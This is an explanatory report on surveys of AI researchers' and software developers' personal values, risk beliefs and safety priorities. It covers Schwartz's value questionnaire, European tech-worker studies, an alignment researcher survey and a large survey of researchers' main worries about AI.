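# Values and safety priorities of AI researchers and developers

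## Values, beliefs about risk and safety priorities

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide what data a system learns from, which tests it has to pass and when customers get it. Over the past decade, social scientists, computer scientists and polling organisations have asked these people what they care about, how dangerous they think the technology is, and how much speed, capability or revenue they would give up to prevent harm. The answers are relevant to how careful the industry is likely to be, but they are easy to misread. People who call safety their top concern can mean different things by it, and even those who agree on every moral question can disagree about whether to release a product.

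### Choices that outsiders rarely see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a general-purpose AI system, one that handles many kinds of task. Developers first gather and filter the training data, and may remove private information or dangerous knowledge. They train a base model on the data for weeks or months. Then they adjust its behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. Finally they add components such as filters for harmful requests, release the system and continue to change it. People have to use judgement at every stage, for instance in deciding what counts as passing a test.

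According to the same report, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and they know least about models that companies use only in-house. Companies withhold some of this information to protect legitimate trade secrets. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that in-house use should concern the public even if every released product is safe. Companies use their best systems to speed up their own research, so private decisions about those systems affect what the public gets later, and how soon. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor" simply because it leaves less information available.

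California's SB 53 now requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used each model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the law nor the code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They would like outsiders to learn, among other things, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and how long models work without anyone steering them.

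None of this proves that developers' personal values determine the direction of AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) based their survey on the hypothesis that researchers have some power over that direction, but they acknowledge that private capital and national security may dominate. If so, developers' values might explain who leaves a company better than they explain what it releases.

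### Two engineers and one release

Values, risk beliefs, safety priorities and conduct are distinct. A *value* is a broad, lasting goal that guides a person's choices across situations, such as security, achievement or concern for others. People also rank these goals against one another, according to Schwartz's (2022) *Understanding values*, a short statement of his theory of ten basic values. A *risk belief* is a factual judgement about how likely or bad a harm is. A *safety priority* is the weight someone gives to preventing harm when it competes with capability, speed or revenue. *Conduct* is what the person then does, such as signing off a release, holding it up or resigning.

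Suppose Ines and Tomas work on an AI tool that helps hospitals decide which patients a doctor should see first. They care equally about human life. Their company can release the tool now or test it for three more months. Ines puts the chance that the tool causes serious harm at 1 in 1,000, and Tomas puts it at 1 in 10. Ines wants to release it now, and Tomas wants to wait.

Some invented numbers show why. Say both agree that serious harm would mean 1,000 deaths, that more testing would halve the chance of it, and that waiting itself costs 10 lives, because hospitals go without a useful tool in the meantime. Ines expects the testing to save 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.5 lives, far fewer than the 10 it costs. Tomas expects it to save 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50. In general a person of this calculating kind will favour delay when

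w × p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H the number of deaths if it happens, r the fraction by which delay cuts the probability, and C the lives that waiting costs. The letter w stands for how heavily the person weighs a death that the product causes against a death that waiting allows. For Ines and Tomas w is 1, and the break-even probability is 1 in 50. Their values are identical and the whole quarrel is over p.

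Suppose Ines's values change but her beliefs stay the same. She still puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, but she holds that a death her product causes counts 30 times as much as one it fails to prevent. The left-hand side comes to 15, and she too asks for a delay. A survey that asked only "should the release wait?" would record the same answer from Ines and Tomas. Yet good evidence that the true chance is 1 in 1,000 would change Tomas's mind but not Ines's, since she already believed it.

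Beliefs about risk include how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. The previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the two, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. If Ines had her original values but thought the harm would kill 100,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, she would expect the testing to save 50 lives and would side with Tomas.

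The value of r also matters and is easy to forget. Tomas might come to think that hospitals would buy a rival's worse tool during the three months, so waiting would cut the overall chance of disaster by only a twentieth. He then expects to save 5 lives and votes for release, though he still puts the danger at 1 in 10. It would be wrong to infer from his vote that he thinks the tool is safe.

Tomas may not have a vote on the release date. His manager can overrule him, or he can keep quiet because he fears for his job. The date is therefore very weak evidence of what he wanted. When he tells an interviewer what he thinks about delay, he is stating a priority, and he gives up little by stating it.

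Values are hard to separate cleanly from beliefs about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues follow the sociologist Eugene Rosa and define risks as possible threats to things that people value. On that definition, someone who does not care about privacy sees no risk in mass surveillance, even if she agrees with a privacy campaigner about every fact. Judgments of severity also mix facts and values. The number of deaths is a matter of fact, but how bad it is to lose one's privacy depends partly on what one values. A question such as "how concerned are you about AI?" combines factual beliefs and values in a single score. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that respondents read the same terms differently, a problem that recurs in the dispute over how many researchers fear human extinction.

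### From values to conduct

Values, beliefs about risk, safety priorities and conduct plausibly form a chain, and a theory from the study of environmentalism describes a version of it. In *A Value-Belief-Norm Theory of Support for Social Movements*, Stern, Dietz and colleagues (1999) propose that people feel obliged to act when they hold certain values, believe that something they value is under threat, and believe that their own actions can help. What they then do depends on their capabilities and constraints. Tomas fits this theory well. He values patients' lives, thinks the tool endangers them and that testing would help, and feels he ought to push for testing. Whether he does depends on his standing in the company.

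The model from Stern and colleagues does not exactly fit a study of developers. It has a felt duty where such a study would have a safety priority, and a person can feel a strong duty to prevent harm but still rank harm prevention below shipping on time. The model also allows values to influence behaviour directly, and it allows for influences from outside the chain.

The difference in setting is a more serious problem. Stern and colleagues wanted to explain public support for the environmental movement, and they tested their theory on a national sample of 420 Americans, who recycle, vote and write letters as private citizens. An AI developer acts as an employee of a firm that may gain from an early release. Pay and position could therefore affect the developer's beliefs as well as their actions. The work itself may also shape beliefs, since someone who has spent years building a system has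 a motive to think it safe, and a survey at a single moment cannot show which came first.

Still, the chain is a sensible order for reviewing the evidence. Questionnaires about personal values come first, followed by surveys about how likely various harms are, along with the question of who answers them. A smaller body of work connects values and beliefs to a preference for caution or speed. To study conduct, researchers need other material: interviews inside firms, career histories, and records of hiring, pay and dissent at particular companies.

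### Three meanings of safety

In research on AI developers, "safety" can refer to at least three concerns. The first is reliability, meaning that a product gives accurate and consistent results even on unusual inputs. The second is protecting the people a system affects, especially groups that face discrimination or loss of privacy. The third is preventing catastrophe, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

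A system can be reliable and still harm people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the example of a system that works perfectly for someone who uses it to marginalise a particular group. Engineers can measure a model's reliability by testing the model alone, but they can't determine whether it is safe that way, because safety depends on the setting in which people use it.

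A developer can also prioritize preventing catastrophe without prioritizing the protection of particular groups, or the reverse. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that commit them to extra safeguards once a model crosses some threshold of dangerous capability. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, note that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discriminatory harm. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere are exceptions. A company could fully comply with such a framework and still release a model that disadvantages Black applicants for housing, while a team could carefully audit hiring software for racial bias without considering extinction. Silva and Oduro, who are critics of the AI safety movement, trace the gap to the movement's intellectual roots, but one can accept that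 the gap exists without accepting their explanation.

Studies differ even on where the borders between the three meanings lie. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts robustness among the traditional concerns of the AI safety community, and assigns fairness, accountability and immediate social effects to a separate AI ethics community. Silva and Oduro, who used language models to help sort 69,290 conference papers, put the robustness of narrow or deployed models in its own category, outside safety. An engineer who works on the robustness of such models could therefore count as a safety researcher in the first study but not in the second.

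AI safety and AI ethics researchers have also done little to agree on terms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers from the two fields on how far each engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score on their scale, so many of the papers classed as disengaged may simply not mention it.

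The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose a broad definition under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition explains what the field's existing projects have in common, and that adopting it would reduce harm by bringing people who study bias or privacy into policy discussions about safety. They also observe that many safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition if asked, but in practice often work with a narrower one, limited to future catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. A researcher may therefore have one meaning in mind when telling a pollster that safety matters and another when choosing a project. Asking respondents to define safety would help only partly, because the definition they give may differ from the one they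 use in their work.

### Whom the studies cover

*Software developers* are the broadest group. Many have never trained an AI model, so a finding about their values describes a profession that AI companies recruit from.

In most surveys, *AI researchers* are people who have recently published an AI paper. O'Donovan and colleagues found them through papers on a public preprint server, while Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 people in 2023, used major conferences and journals. Other surveys use different criteria. One questioned 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, and the Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 people it called AI experts.

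*Alignment researchers* work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Silva and Oduro summarise, describe the wider AI safety community as sharing a commitment to long-term and catastrophic risk, methods, and some of the same funders. Presumably people who already worry about catastrophe seek this work out. If so, a high level of worry among them does not indicate how worried speech recognition researchers are.

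*Practitioners* build, ship or manage AI products inside organisations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, most of which relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. "Responsible AI" is the corporate and academic name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI products. The review treats it as a matter of everyday decisions and trade-offs more than stated principles. The studies are useful for understanding what happens when deadlines conflict with fairness testing, but they were not designed to measure opinions about the fate of humanity.

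*Staff of the leading AI companies*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable models and are probably the people most readers have in mind when they hear what "AI researchers" think. O'Donovan and colleagues fear that it will become harder to hear from researchers as the work moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

The survey's overall average can differ widely from the figure for any one group. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. If, hypothetically, 20% of the first group and 60% of the second wanted slower releases, the average would be 29%, less than half the figure for the second group. Staff at the leading AI companies would make up only part of that second group.

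## Personal values of software developers and alignment researchers, and how they are measured

Researchers have probably measured the personal values of software developers better than those of any other group that builds AI. They used a questionnaire that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed for the general public, which contains no questions about technology. The evidence on alignment researchers is more limited and comes from different questions.

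### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, derives ten values from three requirements of human life: individuals have bodily needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and groups have to survive. Values are the goals through which people express these requirements and talk about them.

| Part of the circle | Value | What the person is after |
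|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself, creating, exploring |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society |
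| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting people or breaking rules |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with personally |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature |

The table lists the values in their order around the circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together. Winning a prize, for example, brings both success and standing. Values on opposite sides conflict, because a person pursuing her own success will sometimes have to neglect someone who needs her help. Two axes summarise these conflicts: openness to change against conservation, and self-transcendence against self-enhancement. "Conservation" here means keeping things as they are, while protecting the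 environment belongs to universalism.

Schwartz found this structure in samples from 67 countries. The circle implies that if older people care more about tradition, they should also care somewhat more about the values next to it, and least about those on the far side. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, tested this on 54,673 people in 29 countries. Age had a correlation of 0.32 with tradition, 0.29 with conformity, 0.23 with security and −0.32 with stimulation, which is on the far side of the circle. Only universalism did not fit the pattern, because it rose with age more than benevolence did.

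*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats values as a circular continuum that researchers can divide into four, ten or nineteen parts, depending on how much detail they want.

### From 21 answers to a value profile

The version relevant to software developers is part of the European Social Survey, a study of attitudes run every two years since 2002. According to the survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023), each participating country draws a random sample of residents aged 15 and over and interviews about 1,500 of them face to face.

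The interviewer reads out 21 short portraits of imaginary people, using "he" for male respondents and "she" for female respondents. The portrait for power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and one for stimulation describes someone who looks for adventure and likes taking risks. Universalism has three portraits, which describe someone who thinks everyone deserves equal treatment, someone who listens to people different from themselves, and someone who cares for nature. The other nine values have two portraits each. After each portrait, the respondent rates how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all").

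The wording is deliberately indirect so that respondents don't have to say in the abstract how important equality is to them. Schwartz also had respondents compare the stranger to themselves, rather than themselves to the stranger. He reasoned that people who start from themselves would think of many things the portrait leaves out and overlook the similarity in values.

GESIS sets out the scoring. The analyst first reverses the answers by subtracting each from 7, so that a higher number means a closer resemblance. She then averages the items that belong to each value, which gives ten raw scores. Finally she subtracts the person's own average over all 21 items, a step called centring. If x₃ is the reversed answer to the third portrait, and so on, the relative score for universalism is

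(x₃ + x₈ + x₁₉) / 3 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₁) / 21

Analysts centre the scores because people use the scale differently. Some people say nearly every portrait is like them and others say hardly any are, and this difference may have little to do with what they care about.

Two invented respondents, Mara and Jonas, illustrate the scoring. Mara answers "like me" to all three universalism portraits, so her raw score is 5.00. She calls nine of the other 18 portraits "very much like me" and nine "like me", which brings her average over all 21 items to 5.43. Her relative score for universalism is therefore 5.00 − 5.43 = −0.43. Jonas answers "like me" to one universalism portrait and "somewhat like me" to the other two, for a raw score of 4.33. He calls nine of the remaining portraits "somewhat like me" and nine "a little like me", so his average is 3.62 and his relative score is 4.33 − 3.62 = 0.71.

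Mara has the higher raw score for universalism, but Jonas gives it higher priority. He ranks it first among his values, while she ranks it below most of hers. The choice of score also changes how they compare with other people. Across the 29 countries, the average raw score for universalism was 4.82, which puts Mara above average and Jonas below. The average relative score was 0.51, which puts Jonas above average and Mara far below.

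Schwartz prefers relative scores because decisions involve trade-offs between values, but centring can discard information. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that someone who rates all values highly may be more guided by values than someone who rates them all low. If so, Mara's enthusiasm is informative about her. They also note that the choice can substantially change results. In a review of 60 studies that they cite, the correlation between valuing power and agreeableness was −0.57 with centred scores and −0.25 with raw ones.

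Centring also makes each person's 21 relative answers add up to zero, so anyone who scores low on some values has to score higher on others. If a group rejects tradition and conformity, its relative scores on other values will rise even if it cares no more about them than other people do.

### How much a score says about a person

Two or three portraits are not much to measure a value with. One check is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the items for a value rise and fall together. GESIS reports alphas from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement. These are low by the usual standards, partly because Schwartz chose items that cover different sides of a value. For example, someone can care about nature but have little interest in hearing from people who disagree with them. When students in Israel and Germany completed a version of the questionnaire twice, some weeks apart,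 their first and second scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.88, which is respectable. Random error also matters less for averages over thousands of people than for Mara alone.

The link from values to conduct is weaker. In the GESIS data, how often people did voluntary or charitable work correlated at 0.06 with benevolence and 0.04 with universalism. The larger correlation accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation between people. Crude measurement lowers such correlations, but even after a generous allowance for that, a universalism score would be a very poor predictor of who volunteers.

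Values show up more clearly in large choices, such as what to study. On a six-point scale, 47 Israeli students of economics or business subjects averaged 3.54 for power, while 36 humanities students averaged 2.66, a wide gap. Schwartz treats the choice of subject as a first step into a profession, so it would not be surprising if software developers' values also differed from other people's.

How far people can act on their values also depends on where they live. The sociologist Andrew Miles, whose work the European Social Survey summarises, studied 15 kinds of behaviour in 25 countries, including helping others, honesty and political activity. Values predicted more of these behaviours in countries with more personal freedom and tolerance, arguably because people there have more say in what they do. If that explanation is right, values should also predict more of what employees do when they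 have higher standing in their company.

### European software developers

Be'ery and Epstein (2025), in *The high-tech elite?*, used European Social Survey data from 2012 to 2020 to examine whether people who work in technology have distinctive values. An earlier conference paper, *The High-Tech Elite?* (2023), describes their method and early results. They applied established statistical definitions to the survey's standard, fairly detailed occupation codes to identify specialists in information and communication technology (ICT). They divided these specialists into developers, who design and build systems, and people who keep systems running, then compared both groups with the general population and with other occupational elites, such as managers and professionals.

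Their tool was linear regression. In outline, the model for each value is

score = constant + b × developer + country + survey round + error

where "developer" is 1 for a developer and 0 for someone in the comparison group. The country and round terms absorb whatever is peculiar to, say, Poland or 2016, so b is the average gap between developers and other people in the same country and year. Be'ery and Epstein then ran each regression again with age, sex, education and income added.

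Tech workers favored openness to change over conservation more strongly than the general population did, and they gave more weight to self-enhancement. Both differences were larger for developers than for other ICT specialists. The journal article describes tech workers' outlook as liberal, in that they value openness to change, individualism and universalism highly and place low value on conservatism. It concludes that developers differ substantively from both other occupations and their non-developer colleagues. The non-developers include IT support and quality assurance staff, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?*, and their values are much like those of managers and professionals. "Tech workers" is therefore too broad a category for studying the people who write software.

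ICT specialists differed from the general population in opposite directions on the two values that make up self-transcendence. They cared more about universalism, the welfare of everyone, and less about benevolence, the welfare of people close to them. In other occupational elites, the two values differed in the same direction. Be'ery and Epstein interpret this as a cosmopolitan wish to improve the wider world more than one's own community. A combined self-transcendence score could hide this pattern because the two differences partly cancel out.

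The link between occupation and values weakened when Be'ery and Epstein controlled for age, sex, education and income, and they concluded that the make-up of the workforce is an important part of the explanation. Many tech workers are young, well-educated and well-paid men. Age alone would produce much of the pattern, since younger people in the survey care more about stimulation and achievement and less about tradition. Education has a partly similar effect. In the GESIS figures, years of schooling had a correlation of 0.16 with self-direction and −0.19 with tradition.

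The original gap is still real despite that result. The uncontrolled comparison describes the values of software developers as they are, young men included. The controlled one is needed to tell whether a developer differs from a lawyer of the same age, sex, education and income. Neither can show whether programming changes people's values or attracts people who already hold them. *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, sets out a registered plan to test this by following the same Germans before, during and after their studies. The study may find little change if values are as stable in adult life as many psychologists think.

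A statistically significant gap can also be small. In national samples of several thousand Italians and South Africans, Schwartz found that men and women differed significantly on all ten values, but only three of those differences had an effect size above 0.25. Even where developers' values are distinctive on average, many developers will have the same priorities as people in other occupations.

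### From European developers to AI developers

Applying these results to AI companies requires several further assumptions. The first is that they hold in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have their headquarters, since the survey covers only Europe and a few nearby countries. *Let that sink in* (2025), by the same research team, suggests that some attitudes differ between countries. American tech workers' liberal cultural views tended to recur elsewhere, but their economic preferences and distrust of the establishment did not.

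The occupation codes are a bigger obstacle because they do not separate people who build AI from people who build payroll software or games, and a machine learning scientist at a university may well count as a lecturer rather than a developer. Even with more detailed codes, the survey would include too few AI developers to analyze. If one adult in 50 were a developer, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 developers, of whom perhaps one or two would work on AI. The data also end in 2020, before the current AI boom.

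People in different countries understand the portraits somewhat differently, but Be'ery and Epstein mostly avoid this problem because they compare developers with other people in the same country. GESIS found that the items relate to the values in much the same way across the 29 countries, but that people who hold a value equally strongly may answer differently depending on where they live. People in Denmark and Bulgaria who care equally about conformity, for example, may give different answers about following rules. When GESIS fitted a model that allowed no such differences, a standard index of fit fell from 0.887 to 0.804, and by the rule GESIS used, a fall of more than 0.01 is too much. Ranking countries by their average scores is therefore unsafe. A similar problem could still arise between occupations. One portrait describes a person who likes thinking up new ideas, and a programmer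 may identify with it more because of his job than because of his ideals.

*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a new 20-item scale that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round. It has simpler, gender-neutral portraits, nearly all one sentence long, which respondents read for themselves online or on paper. Old and new scores are not directly comparable, so later data will not simply extend the existing series. Sommer and colleagues do expect the order in which people rank the values to stay much the same.

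Even a perfect measurement of AI developers' values would not establish how those values affect safety. The two security portraits describe someone who avoids personal danger and someone who wants a strong state to defend its citizens. Neither has much to do with whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. A developer with low conservation scores might be relaxed about untested products, or might only dislike rules and customs. Her universalism could also make her more anxious than most people about harm to humanity. The profile does not show which tendency would be stronger, and that presumably depends on what she believes about the risks.

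### A questionnaire that AI researchers have not taken

No published study appears to have measured the personal values of AI researchers, or of staff at the leading AI companies, with Schwartz's questionnaire or any other standard inventory. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to measure the values that language models express. The survey in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) included 175 AI practitioners, but it asked which values matter in AI technology, not in the respondents' own lives.

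Schwartz estimates that nine out of ten people finish the 21-item version of the questionnaire in two to five minutes, so its length is hardly a reason not to use it. Getting candid answers from the right people would be harder, because few people invited to surveys of AI researchers reply, and those who do might want to look good.

*Value Portrait* (2025), a study of language models that also gave the questionnaire to human participants, argues that people flatter themselves less when judging how similar they are to a described person than when agreeing with statements about themselves, though it concedes that people may not know their own values. Schwartz cites studies in Finland and Israel that found no link between people's tendency to present themselves favourably and how important they said their values were.

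But these studies did not survey people whose employers were in the news. A programmer who takes the European Social Survey answers more than 200 questions on topics such as religion and immigration, and has no reason to think anyone will study her as a programmer. An employee of an AI company who got the same portraits in a survey about AI would guess the purpose and know which answers make her industry look responsible.

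Centring would do little to correct for flattering answers. If Jonas exaggerated every answer by one step, his raw scores and his average would all rise by 1, so his relative scores would not change. If he exaggerated only the three universalism answers, his raw universalism score would rise by 1 but his average by only 3/21, or 0.14, so his relative score would rise from 0.71 to 1.57. Centring therefore removes uniform exaggeration but leaves most of the selective kind, which is the kind to expect from people with a reputation to protect. A researcher could reduce selective exaggeration by placing the portraits in a general survey of professionals, with AI staff as one group among many.

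### What alignment researchers value, and what they think their colleagues value

The nearest substitute is a survey of people who work on AI safety. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report answers from about 125 alignment researchers, collected for AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment research programme. They recruited almost all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI safety community, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The donations totalled $3,720, which implies 93 eligible respondents.

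Most of the respondents were under 30, and 84% were male. About 55% called themselves at least somewhat politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation. The sample included at least one researcher each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as people from universities, training programmes and small non-profits. The share of all alignment researchers who answered is unknown, because nobody knows how many saw the post. People who read the forum and enjoy surveys were presumably more likely to take part.

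Berg and colleagues measured personality with the Big Five, a widely used model of five broad traits. The alignment researchers scored higher than a general population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The largest gap was on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions strongly, and Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to bad outcomes helps draw people into the field. This is plausible, but the comparison sample came from an earlier paper that tested the personality scales, and the two samples may differ in age and sex as well as occupation. On other scales, fewer than 15% of respondents showed a strong taste for risk, and more than 70% were extremely patient about money, preferring larger sums later to smaller ones now.

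A version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measured respondents' moral outlook on three scales. Traditionalism covers respect for authority and custom, compassion covers care and fairness, and liberty covers personal freedom, including freedom from government control and the right to keep one's wealth. Respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and their liberty scores were spread around the middle. The low traditionalism resembles the European developers' low regard for conservation, and is perhaps to be expected of any young, mostly progressive group.

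The high compassion scores are harder to interpret. Berg and colleagues report the moral scores on the original scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which raises Mara's problem again because a high compassion score does not measure what a person would give up for it. Most people probably like to think of themselves as compassionate, and the survey's questions were direct and its subject obvious. Without answers to the same questions from researchers who build more capable systems, the result cannot show that alignment researchers care more about other people than these colleagues do.

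The survey asked many questions twice, first about the respondent's own view and then about what the alignment community as a whole believes. Respondents predicted well which research directions their colleagues found promising, but they misjudged their colleagues on several other subjects. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how many would choose high intelligence as the single quality that makes someone most effective, and underestimated support for a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills. In spring 2024, most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they believed their colleagues were.

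Some of these predictions may have been correct, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, while Berg and colleagues checked the predictions against the 125 or so people who answered. If the most senior or most worried researchers ignored the post, the sample could differ enough from the community to make an accurate prediction look wrong. The accurate guesses about research directions are some evidence against this, since a very unusual sample should have produced errors there too.

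Of the gaps in perception relevant here, the widest was over capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. One statement read, "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." Another called progress in capabilities and alignment research "mutually exclusive goals". Respondents tended to disagree with both statements, yet they predicted that the community would see the two kinds of work as incompatible. Berg and colleagues infer that alignment researchers think capabilities are already advancing so fast that their own work would hardly speed them up. A simpler reading of the answers to the first statement is that almost any useful research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so agreeing would mean giving up most of the field. A researcher could disagree with the statement and still refuse to work on a larger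 model.

Over 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. This can be consistent with their tolerance for capability side effects, because a researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down may still think that, as long as it does not, dropping a promising safety project because its findings might advance capabilities would do more harm than good.

Berg and colleagues also tried to predict such opinions from personality and moral scores, using a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. The predictions were significantly better than chance, and the liberty score was the most informative for the statement on pausing or slowing AI. This is one of the few results that connect a value to a safety priority in people who work on AI, but it is fragile because the survey was exploratory and the sample was small. The result also does not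 show whether people with high liberty scores supported or opposed a pause. The statement did not mention governments, so the fact that governments might have to enforce a pause is weak grounds for guessing that these people opposed it. Berg and colleagues leave the reaction to an enforced pause for a later survey.

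## What AI researchers say about risk, and how the question changes the answer

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked different questions about risk and got results that seem to contradict each other. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. In December of the same year, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Half of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The samples also differed, but far less than the questions did, and a researcher could honestly put the chance at 10% while naming something else as their main worry.

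### One worry in an empty box

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their survey sample from 43,325 papers in four AI categories of a preprint server. The papers had 165,226 authors, including scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors and kept 4,260 completed responses. Of the respondents who named a country, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China.

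The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" came with an empty box, and 3,718 people wrote something in it. Software for finding topics in text proved unhelpful, so one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to as many as three of them. Some of the results were:

| Category | Share of answers | What the coders counted |
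|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
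| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common answer, but only about one in ten respondents gave it. That is roughly three times the share who named existential risk, so "only 3%" overstates how dismissive respondents were of that risk.

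The result also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. Existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, and two smaller categories for superintelligent systems and unspecified safety fears add up to 12% of answers. This is an upper limit because an answer could count in several categories (all the shares together come to about 137%), and because the superintelligence category includes someone who wrote only that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) was the most interesting one. The team's own grouping of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use covers nearly 25% of answers. Researchers therefore worried more about what people do with AI than about AI escaping control, but only by roughly two to one.

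Some categories describe causes and others describe outcomes. Someone might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills most of humanity, which includes both a cause and an outcome. If he writes only "bad actors", the coders can record only malicious use. But that category also covers other fears. O'Donovan and colleagues quote one respondent under malicious use who ruled out a rogue superintelligence and worried about people deploying much stupider systems for their own benefit.

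The same researchers also selected harms from a list, most often disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. When they described their main worry in their own words, privacy came up in 4.0% of answers, security in 1.2% and fraud in 0.9%. People will select harms from a list that they would not have named as their main worry.

### Optimists who want developers held responsible

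Most of the researchers (87%) said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% said that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers could see no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues compare a worldwide sample with a national one, though they found no substantial differences between their British respondents and the rest.

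The public and the researchers disagreed much less about harms. Both groups chose the same top three, but the public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact.

American data show a similar gap in optimism. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which Portfolio summarises, 56% of AI experts and 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked a comparable question and found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public answered favourably. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both studies.

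People who say that AI's risks and benefits are balanced may expect enormous benefits and enormous risks, or little of either. Luye Bao and colleagues, in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, separated these people by looking at ratings of risk and benefit together. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both as high, and 20.6% were simply positive. Among the public, the figures were 21.2% and 4.4%. The large share of scientists who saw both as high doesn't fit the picture of a profession divided into optimists and doomsayers.

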